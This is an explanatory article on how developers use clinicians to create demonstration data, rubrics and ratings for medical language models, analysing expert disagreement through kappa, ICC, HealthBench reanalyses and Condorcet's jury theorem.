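# Using Medical Guideline Methods to Create Demonstration Data for AI in Expert Fields

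## What is demonstration data, and who supplies it for medicine?

Demonstration data are example prompts, like those a user might type, paired with answers that a developer trains a language model to imitate. Developers need these examples because in pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. A model that does this well has learned a good deal of medicine, but it has no particular tendency to use it to answer questions. It may continue a patient's question with more patients' questions, because pages on health forums often continue that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully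 and safely.

Developers close the gap in later stages of training. Somebody decides on the target behaviour, which is what the model should do in a given kind of situation, and somebody turns that decision into data. This is easy enough for a request to shorten an email, but often not for a medical question, because qualified people disagree about what a good answer is. Whoever supplies the data settles the disagreement, knowingly or not.

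### One question, four forms of data

A man might type, "I'm 52 and my father had prostate cancer. Should I have a PSA test?" PSA is a protein that the prostate makes. A high level in the blood may point to cancer, though it often has a harmless cause.

To make a demonstration, a doctor writes out the whole reply: "It's worth considering. Your father's cancer raises your own risk, and how much depends partly on his age when doctors found it. The test can catch a cancer early. It can also lead to treatment for a tumour that would never have troubled you. How old was he, and do you have any symptoms?" An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive token of the reply more probable after that prompt. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it works much like pretraining but uses much more carefully chosen text. It matters a lot in medicine that the model learns to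 imitate the reply's tone and length as well as its advice, and that nothing in the data marks which parts the doctor thought essential.

Comparing replies is less work for the expert than writing them. The model produces two replies, say the one above and "Yes, every man over 50 should have one", and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply *x* a score *r(x)*. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the original model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the original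 model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

A rubric spells out what the comparison leaves implicit. For the PSA question it might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that a father with prostate cancer raises the man's risk | 5 |
| Explains that the test can find cancers that would never have caused harm | 5 |
| Asks about the father's age at diagnosis or about other relatives | 3 |
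| Suggests talking the choice over with a doctor | 2 |
| Claims that a normal result rules out cancer | −6 |

A grader, now usually another language model, checks the reply against each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the 15 positive points available. A reply that meets the first, second and fourth criteria earns 12 points, a score of 0.8, but if it also contains the false reassurance, the score drops to 0.4. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) formalizes this by giving each prompt *q* a set of pairs (*c*, *w*), where *c* is a criterion in ordinary language and *w* is its whole-number point value. A reward function then turns the grader's verdicts into a single number. In that study, training began with a short supervised phase to stabilize the structure of the replies, followed by reinforcement learning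 on the rubric scores.

Written policies are the form that takes the least expert effort per training example. A policy might read: "When a user asks whether to have a screening test, explain what it can find and what harm can follow, ask for facts that would change the advice, and leave the decision to the user where reasonable patients choose differently." The developer gives a model this text and thousands of prompts. The model drafts replies, criticises them against the policy and rewrites them. The developer then trains on the rewritten replies, usually with the policy removed, so that the trained model follows it without being shown it. Constitutional AI is a well-known version of this method. A single sentence from a clinician can shape ten thousand training examples this way, so a mistake in that sentence can affect all of them.

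### Hired labellers, then a handful of clinicians

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022, made the recipe of demonstrations followed by comparisons widely known. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI, using a screening test meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The stated aims did not include knowledge of a profession. The demonstration set held about 13,000 prompts and the comparison set 33,000. For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers preferred the output of a resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

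Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves. The researchers also set priorities that no labeller could see from a single prompt. When criteria conflicted, for instance when a user asked for something potentially harmful, the researchers put helpfulness first in the training data but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

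Google's Med-PaLM brought clinicians into the job, though very few of them. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, drew consumer health questions at random from three datasets and asked five clinicians in the US and UK to write model answers. After filtering they had 40 examples. Because computing and clinicians' time were both expensive, they left the underlying model, Flan-PaLM, untouched and trained only a short string of numbers that sits in front of every prompt. A second group of nine clinicians then judged answers to 140 new questions without knowing who or what had written them. The final figures appeared in the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, in 2023:

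| Share of answers that clinicians judged to | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| carry a possibility of harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Three of the rows show impressive improvement for only 40 examples, but the result in the last row got worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the model to write longer, more detailed answers, which leave out less but give more room for error. That fits what can be expected of imitation, since a few dozen demonstrations can convey a manner of answering but not much medicine. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the results also reflect each rater's personal leanings, to an extent nobody can determine.

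The clinicians threw out questions for which they felt unable to write an "ideal" answer, for example because the information needed was not known. This filtering is sensible quality control, but it left the training set with few examples of what to do when clinicians can't settle the answer, a common situation in practice.

### Who writes the examples now

By 2025 expert time had become the main constraint, and developers began to use it differently. Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, compare three ways of building a medical training set: experts write everything, a model writes everything, or experts write a first batch and a model expands it. Developers have also looked for ways to use less expert time on rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models to write between 7 and 20 criteria per medical question,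 each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The models worked from reference answers in existing datasets, which stood in for experts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces a separate rubric for every question with a reusable set of general criteria. Models trained with these criteria performed about as well as models trained with human-written, question-specific ones, at much lower cost.

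*ConRub-Med* (2026) goes furthest and borrows the vocabulary of panels. Three different language models each propose criteria for a medical question, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Two medical experts, who did not know which method had produced which rubric, rated the results as more clinically relevant than a single model's criteria, so the filter is useful. But agreement among three models trained on much the same internet text is weak evidence that doctors would agree, and physicians were involved only at the end, to rate the results.

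At OpenAI, medical experts have moved towards evaluating responses. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 sample responses, and that OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. The company also asked physicians to write responses, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from the model GPT-5.5 Instant above the physician-written ones on accuracy, communication, completeness and other qualities. If a current model writes better replies than doctors do, it has little to gain from imitating theirs. Doctors can still judge what a reply should contain, and whether it is right to advise a test at all.

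### OpenAI's mental health work of October 2025

The best-documented case of this division of labour concerns conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Such conversations are a small share of the total but still numerous. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

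OpenAI followed five steps: it mapped the types of potential harm, began to measure them, reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts, retrained the model and changed the product, and then measured again. The process centred on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. OpenAI used these guides for both training and scoring. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing model responses, rating their safety, and giving general advice on the approach.

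In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are hovering over the house and stealing their thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges the fear, states flatly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, offers a breathing and grounding exercise, and suggests talking to a professional or texting a crisis line. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether the model should contradict the belief so flatly, or about the length of the reply.

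OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings (responses rated) | Compliance in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507) | 50% to 97% |

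The three columns measure different things. The live-traffic estimates and the automated tests compare the new model with the previous GPT-5 and count compliance with OpenAI's taxonomies, so they show that the model came to follow the company's written policy, but not whether that policy was right. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and used language models to grade the results. This choice of cases partly accounts for the low starting scores. The clinicians' column is the most independent of the three and shows smaller improvements, though the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-5 baseline used in the other two columns.

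OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. It describes this as "fair" reliability and notes that even experts sometimes differ on what the best response is.

OpenAI did not disclose how it handled those differences, which arose in roughly a quarter of the judgements. It may have taken the majority view, asked another clinician to decide, had the raters discuss the case, or let its staff choose the reading that best suited the taxonomy. The company also did not say how many ideal responses clinicians wrote, how these entered training, or whether clinicians voted on the taxonomies or only commented on drafts. Clinicians clearly had some influence, but OpenAI has not said who made the final decisions.

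Other large developers have published less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in December 2025 that it rewards Claude in training for "appropriate" answers about suicide and self-harm. It defines "appropriate" through feedback from people and data that it generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with in-house experts advising. It reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of test scenarios with several exchanges, compared with 56% for an earlier model, but it gave no number of clinicians and no agreement rate. Yet when Anthropic funds outsiders to build wellbeing evaluations, it asks them to state what counts as a pass or a fail and to involve clinical experts in design and validation. Google's *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes clinical, engineering and safety teams training the Gemini model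 to encourage help-seeking and not to reinforce false beliefs, but gives no figures on the clinicians, the data or the agreement between raters.

### How to read an agreement figure

OpenAI's 71–77% is a percentage agreement, the share of items on which raters reach the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to misread, because two people who rate at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to be expected by chance, then

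κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians each rate 100 responses, with these invented results:

| | Second clinician: desirable | Second clinician: undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician: desirable** | 67 | 13 |
| **First clinician: undesirable** | 13 | 7 |

The two clinicians agree on 74 of the 100 responses, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range. Each calls 80% of the responses desirable, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor. It is low because, as the table shows, both clinicians object to only 7 of the 33 responses that at least one of them objects to. If each clinician had called half of the responses undesirable, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 74% agreement would give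 a kappa of 0.48.

OpenAI published neither a kappa nor the proportions needed to calculate one. Agreement of 71–77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.09 to 0.28 if the ratings split 80/20, and 0.42 to 0.54 if they split evenly. On one widely used scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, but OpenAI may have meant the ordinary word. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, which had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The tasks were too different to compare these rates with the psychiatrists', since the contractors were judging replies to mostly everyday requests.

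This form of kappa suits verdicts in categories. For numerical scores, such as a quality rating from 1 to 7, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers being rated. If differences between answers account for a variance of 3, and differences between raters plus random noise account for a variance of 1, the ICC is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Some versions of the ICC ignore consistent differences in how harshly raters score, and some measure the reliability of the average of several raters' scores, which is higher than that of a single rater's. An ICC of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

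### Three reasons why an answer is contested

We can't tell from any of these statistics why people disagree. For example, one doctor might say yes to the man who asked about the PSA test, while another might tell him to wait.

The two doctors may be picturing different men, because the prompt leaves out the father's age at diagnosis, whether any brothers or uncles had the disease, and whether the man has symptoms. If both doctors had these facts, they might well agree. This kind of doubt is called reducible uncertainty because more information about the case would remove it. It is as much a defect of the prompt as of the experts.

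Doctors may also have all the facts about a patient but too little evidence. A trial of screening in men at average risk doesn't settle how much screening would benefit a man whose father had the disease, so each doctor relies on experience. Only more research would help, not more information from the man. The evidence also changes, so *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* warns that a model may reproduce a past consensus, and that for some groups of patients no consensus exists.

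Third, the doctors may agree on every number but weigh them differently. One thinks a small chance of avoiding death from cancer is worth a larger chance of incontinence or impotence after treatment that may prove unnecessary, and the other doesn't. In that case, the patient's view should count for more than either doctor's. Singhal and colleagues caution that clinicians' assessments of harm may also differ with location, lived experience and culture, and all the clinicians who wrote Med-PaLM's examples worked in the US or the UK.

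In real ratings, the three causes of disagreement are mixed together. OpenAI's clinicians might have reached only 74% agreement because the transcripts left out a patient's history, because research on chatbots and psychosis is so new, or because they hold different views about when to contradict a delusion. A longer transcript could supply the missing history, but it wouldn't resolve the other two causes.

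## How much do medical experts disagree about a good answer, and why?

OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict only 71–77% of the time, and nobody outside the company can tell what they were disagreeing about. Two studies from 2026 could examine disagreement more closely because the researchers had every individual rating, but their conclusions seem to conflict. In one, three psychiatrists disagreed because each had a stable view of what a good reply is. In the other, which covers 186 physicians, the physician's identity explained almost none of the variation in judgements. The difference matters to developers because the choice of experts determines what the model learns if experts hold stable views, whereas it makes more sense to fix the questions if they don't.

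### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from invented users with symptoms of conditions including depression, psychosis and addiction. The messages varied in severity and in how plainly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and comparing their scores on practice examples. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply.

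The ICC was low on every factor:

| Factor | ICC, single rater | Lowest and highest average given by a psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 2.13, 3.82 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 3.78, 4.28 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 2.94, 4.19 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 3.69, 4.42 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 3.51, 4.20 |
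| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.54, 3.94 |

Pooled over all factors, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.269, so almost three quarters of the variation in scores came from the raters or from noise. Values under 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more where the stakes were high. Their scores lay on average 0.602 points from the three raters' mean for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the least disputed topic. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although their own figure for hallucinations is marginally higher. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically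 significant, but it is 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale.

Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes revealed three outlooks, all respectable ways to practise psychiatry. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. Psychiatrist B worried about replies so cold that the user closes the chat and never seeks help. Psychiatrist C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and gave the lowest marks overall.

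The outlooks conflicted on boundaries, the factor for how clearly a model explains its limits. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. For A it was enough that the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, was −0.203 here, which is worse than chance. A constant gap between raters' scores is enough to produce a negative alpha, even if A didn't favor the replies that C disliked. If one rater gives everything a 4 and another gives everything a 2, they never agree, whereas scores drawn at random from their pooled ratings would match half the time.

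Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values, which more calibration wouldn't settle, but the wording of the scale also contributed. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A score of 2 meant no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that never mentions being an AI, makes no diagnosis and suggests seeing a therapist fits neither description. It would be reasonable for A to reward the referral and for C to mark down the missing disclaimer. With two yes-or-no questions instead of one scale, they might have agreed on both answers and still differed about whether the disclaimer should be compulsory.

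The two harm scales have a different problem. In the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues treat a high score as meaning more harm when they discuss the results. C gave the highest scores on both scales. On their reading, C judged the replies harshly on every scale. On the printed scale, C thought the replies were safer than A or B did, but also cold and bad at stating their limits. That opinion is possible, but it differs from the one the paper attributes to C.

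Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from the effect of the person. All three had also trained in the US. Jafari and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### Sixty thousand judgements on HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, scores models' answers to health questions against written criteria. Physicians also judged many answers by hand so that the automated grader could be compared with them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed those judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each case consists of one conversation, one reply and one of 34 criteria, and the physician decides only whether the reply meets the criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Physicians split on 22.5%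 of the cases. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of cases, so a split nearly always means one against one.

The main method is a variance decomposition. It treats each judgement as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, the ease of the criterion and a remainder, and works out how much each part varies:

1. Count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The judgements then have a total variance of about 0.181.
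2. Compare the physicians. Some say "met" more often than their colleagues do, even after allowing for luck and for the criteria they happened to get. These differences in leniency have a variance of 0.0043, or 2.4% of the total.
3. Compare the criteria in the same way. Replies meet some of them nearly always and others much less often. This accounts for 0.0286, or 15.8%.
4. The remainder is 0.1477, or 81.8%. It depends on the particular case, on how a particular physician saw that case, or on chance.

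The 81.8% overstates disagreement because it also includes differences between replies that physicians agree on. If every physician can see that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference still goes into the remainder, because the calculation has no separate term for it. The published figures allow a rough correction. When two people give scores of 0 or 1, the average variance between their scores on the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, so here it is 0.225 / 2, or about 0.113. That is 62% of the total variance. The other 38% comes from differences between cases, which both physicians see. The criteria can explain at most 15.8 points of that 38, so at least a fifth of the total variance is agreed difference between replies that the calculation counts as remainder.

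Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted when physicians would disagree. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference. A model using the length and wording of the texts scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and one using a numerical representation of their meaning scored 0.485.

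Missing information did better. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on tags for some of the prompts, marking whether the uncertainty in them was reducible (the user had left something out or been unclear) or irreducible (medicine has no settled answer). The tags cover 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split on | Odds ratio against no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
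| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are about two and a half times as high when information is missing (28 to 72) as when there is no uncertainty (13.2 to 86.8). With irreducible uncertainty, the odds are almost the same as with none (an odds ratio of 1.01), which is surprising because weak evidence might be expected to divide doctors. But these physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion rather than choosing a treatment, and two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a reply describes the evidence as unsettled. Medical ambiguity therefore needn't make replies hard to grade, though this doesn't mean that doctors agree on what to do in ambiguous cases. None of the tags covers differences in values, so the data can't show how much those contribute to disagreement.

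### Why the two results are compatible

Both papers report ICCs, but the ICCs measure different things. Jafari and colleagues give the share of variation that comes from the replies, so their low figure of 0.269 means the psychiatrists agreed poorly. The 2.4% in the HealthBench reanalysis is the share that comes from the physicians, so it means the physicians differed little in how leniently they graded. The HealthBench figure comparable to the psychiatrists' 0.269 is 0.38, because two physicians have 38% of the variance in common. The physicians agreed better than the psychiatrists did, but by less than comparing "poor reliability" with "2.4%" suggests.

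The 2.4% also covers only one kind of stable difference, a general tendency to say "met". An expert's outlook rarely makes them lenient or strict about everything. Psychiatrist C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but close to B on correctness and relevance, and much of this cancels out in an overall average. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is 0.82 on boundaries but 0.08 when all eight factors are pooled, so a measure of overall leniency would miss most of the conflict over disclaimers.

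Borgohain and Mariathas come close to testing this. They mention that when they allowed each physician a personal standard for each criterion, the new term accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criteria and left the remainder unchanged. That would put personal standards at roughly 8% of the variance, over three times as much as general leniency but still a small part of the 62% that separates two physicians on the same case. The estimate is shaky because the average physician made about 330 judgements, or some ten per criterion.

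The designs suit different questions. Having three people rate everything shows each person's pattern in detail, and interviews can then explain it, but three people are too few to show how widespread a pattern is. A pool of 186 physicians can show how widely leniency varies, but with two judgements per case and no interviews, we can't tell why two physicians disagreed on a particular case. Neither study had anyone rate the same item twice, so neither can separate considered opinions from momentary ones. Momentary opinions may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

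Agreement is also low outside psychiatry. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked senior diabetes specialists in the UK to rate 288 answers to patients' questions, half written by a chatbot and half by clinicians. Three specialists scored each answer on six five-point scales. The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.324, almost exactly the psychiatrists' range, and the ICC for overall quality was 0.272. The lowest was for clinical accuracy, which ought to be the least subjective of the six. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counselling experts who rated simulated sessions in Japanese had single-rater ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales.

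These studies all used scales from good to bad that left a lot of room for interpretation, and in the first two, the answers were mostly decent. Having few bad answers lowers an ICC by itself. In the earlier example, the ICC was 0.75, with a variance of 3 between answers and 1 from everything else. If good answers replaced the bad ones and the variance between answers dropped to 0.3, the ICC would fall to 0.23, although the raters would be exactly as consistent as before. The diabetes specialists gave the chatbot an average of 4.40 out of 5 for accuracy and the clinicians 3.84, which left them few clear failures to agree on. As models improve, ICCs on such scales will tend to fall even if experts agree as well as ever.

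Whether people disagree about a case can also depend largely on what they are asked about it. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 computer science students judge the same 720 pairs of everyday chatbot replies in two ways, by scoring each reply and by picking the better of the two. Overall agreement was similar, but the two methods produced very different sets of badly disputed items, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students weren't clinicians and the topics weren't medical, but a similar effect among physicians might explain why so much of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained.

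### Agreement on a structured form

Agreement was much higher (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77) in a study of suicide risk, the subject that divided the psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked VERA-MH, the mental health company Spring Health's automated safety test for chatbots, against six of the company's licensed clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. They completed a 30-item form with definitions rather than giving marks out of five, and their answers determined a category, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", in each of five areas.

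| | Jafari and colleagues | HealthBench reanalysis | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists | 186 physicians | 6 clinicians from one company |
| Raters per item | 3 | usually 2 | 3 |
| Judgement | 1 to 5 on eight broad factors | met or not met, 34 criteria | 30 defined items, leading to four categories in five areas |
| Agreement between pairs of raters | 32–38% gave identical scores | about 77% | 83% |
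| Agreement beyond chance | 0.27 (ICC) | about 0.38 (estimate) | 0.77 (alpha) |

The raw percentage of agreement is similar in HealthBench and VERA-MH, but agreeing is much easier in HealthBench, where raters choose between two options and 77% of the verdicts are "met", than in VERA-MH, where raters use four options fairly evenly.

The VERA-MH form already settled some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm" for boundaries, unless it does something worse. Raters with A's views and C's views would both tick that box, whatever they thought of the rule. An alpha of 0.77 therefore means that clinicians can apply Spring Health's rules consistently, but it isn't evidence that clinicians elsewhere would have written the same rules, although Spring Health did consult outside clinicians,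 researchers and people with lived experience.

It also helped that the six clinicians had the same employer, trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues warn that shared habits may have inflated the agreement figure. Even so, at least one clinician dissented in 25% of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This is partly because the worst item decides the category, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can land at opposite ends.

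VERA-MH differs from the psychiatrists' study in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the form. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) changed only the procedure. Six physicians judged 300 answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. On correctness, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences. On relevance, it fell from 0.71 to about 0.30. On whether the answer warned of risks, agreement was poor for whole answers (0.24), and for sentences it was 0.43 or 0.27, depending on how the researchers combined the sentence ratings. This is probably because a physician can check a factual claim within a single sentence, but has to read the whole answer to judge its relevance or notice that a warning is missing.

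A reference answer also helps experts agree, at least on facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) showed ten physicians the accepted answer to each exam-style question and asked them whether models' answers were correct. The physicians reached an average kappa of 0.612 without any training together. When they rated how hard each question was, with no reference, their alpha was 0.208.

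### Doctors disagree about diagnoses too

An alpha of 0.77 is high for psychiatry. For *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and alpha was 0.48. Psychiatrists did not do reliably better than trainees, and doctors with 15 years' experience did no better than beginners.

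The HealthBench finding about missing information doesn't explain this result, because every case contained enough facts for a diagnosis. With a textbook description of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors gave the expected answer. With one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors fixed on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones. The doctors weren't told to go through the formal criteria one by one. Experts can disagree even when they have complete information if they weigh it differently.

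The history of psychiatric diagnosis suggests that procedure can help experts agree, but the evidence is messy. For schizophrenia, Boberg and colleagues list a kappa of 0.57 from a 1974 review, 0.81 from the trials of DSM-III, the 1980 American manual that introduced explicit criteria, and 0.46 from the trials of the later DSM-5. Trials of the international manual ICD-11 gave 0.87. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* attributes the gap between DSM-5 and ICD-11 to study methods, since the DSM-5 raters saw patients at different times and without a structured interview. But it also reports a meta-analysis in which the type of interview did not explain why results differed between studies.

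Experts can also disagree when they examine tissue rather than listen to patients. In another breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia.

### What a better procedure could remove

The HealthBench tags give a rough estimate of how much disagreement could be avoided by repairing the prompts. Physicians disagreed on about 1,640 of the 8,526 tagged cases. If they had disagreed on cases with missing information only as often as on those with no uncertainty, the number would have been about 1,130, nearly a third lower. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the effect as modest because the tags account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But that figure measures how well the tags predict whether physicians will disagree on a given case, not how many disagreements would disappear.

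A third is probably optimistic. Nobody has added the missing facts and asked the physicians again, and the published comparison does not adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying. Completing the prompts also changes the task, because real users leave things out and a model has to learn what to do when that happens. For the man asking about a PSA test, a panel would need to agree on a reply to the question as he typed it, which might mean asking how old his father was at diagnosis. The panel would then need to agree on further replies for when he has answered.

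Splitting a broad scale into separate items should remove disagreements caused by unclear criteria, where two experts see the same facts but score them differently, as A and C did with disclaimers. If the results of Bologna and colleagues hold more widely, the gain will be largest for factual accuracy and smallest for omissions and overall fit. Disagreements caused by momentary lapses should also decrease with a second look or a second rater, which catches many of them, but no one will know how common these lapses are until physicians grade the same replies twice.

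When experts disagree because their values differ, Jafari and colleagues fear that long discussion would only produce conformity, and they would rather preserve the disagreement than average it away. That worry is fair for a study meant to find out what experts think. But a developer has to train the model to do something about disclaimers, and if nobody sets a rule, the answer will depend on whether A or C wrote the example. A panel can't make A and C want the same thing, but it can have them argue about the rule once, before anyone writes or scores hundreds of replies, and record who disagreed.

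## What do crowds, single experts and majority votes get right and wrong?

Panels are expensive to convene, and most developers instead rely on one trusted expert, or question several people separately and keep the most common answer. The mathematical case for counting votes is good, but it depends on conditions that medical questions often don't meet.

### When five raters beat one

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a jury that decides by majority reaches the right verdict. Suppose five physicians judge whether a reply contains a dangerous error. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

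- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309.

These add up to 0.837, so five mediocre raters make one fairly good one. With 25 raters the majority would almost never be wrong. The arithmetic changes completely if the raters are usually wrong, or if they make the same mistakes:

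| Raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time but all share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 80% |

In the last column, all the raters get the same one case in five wrong, for example because a fact has changed since they left medical school. Each rater is right on 87.5% of the other cases, so individual accuracy is still 70% overall. Adding raters reduces the random errors but not the shared ones, so the majority is never right more than 80% of the time. If the physicians all followed the same textbook on everything, five votes would be no more accurate than one.

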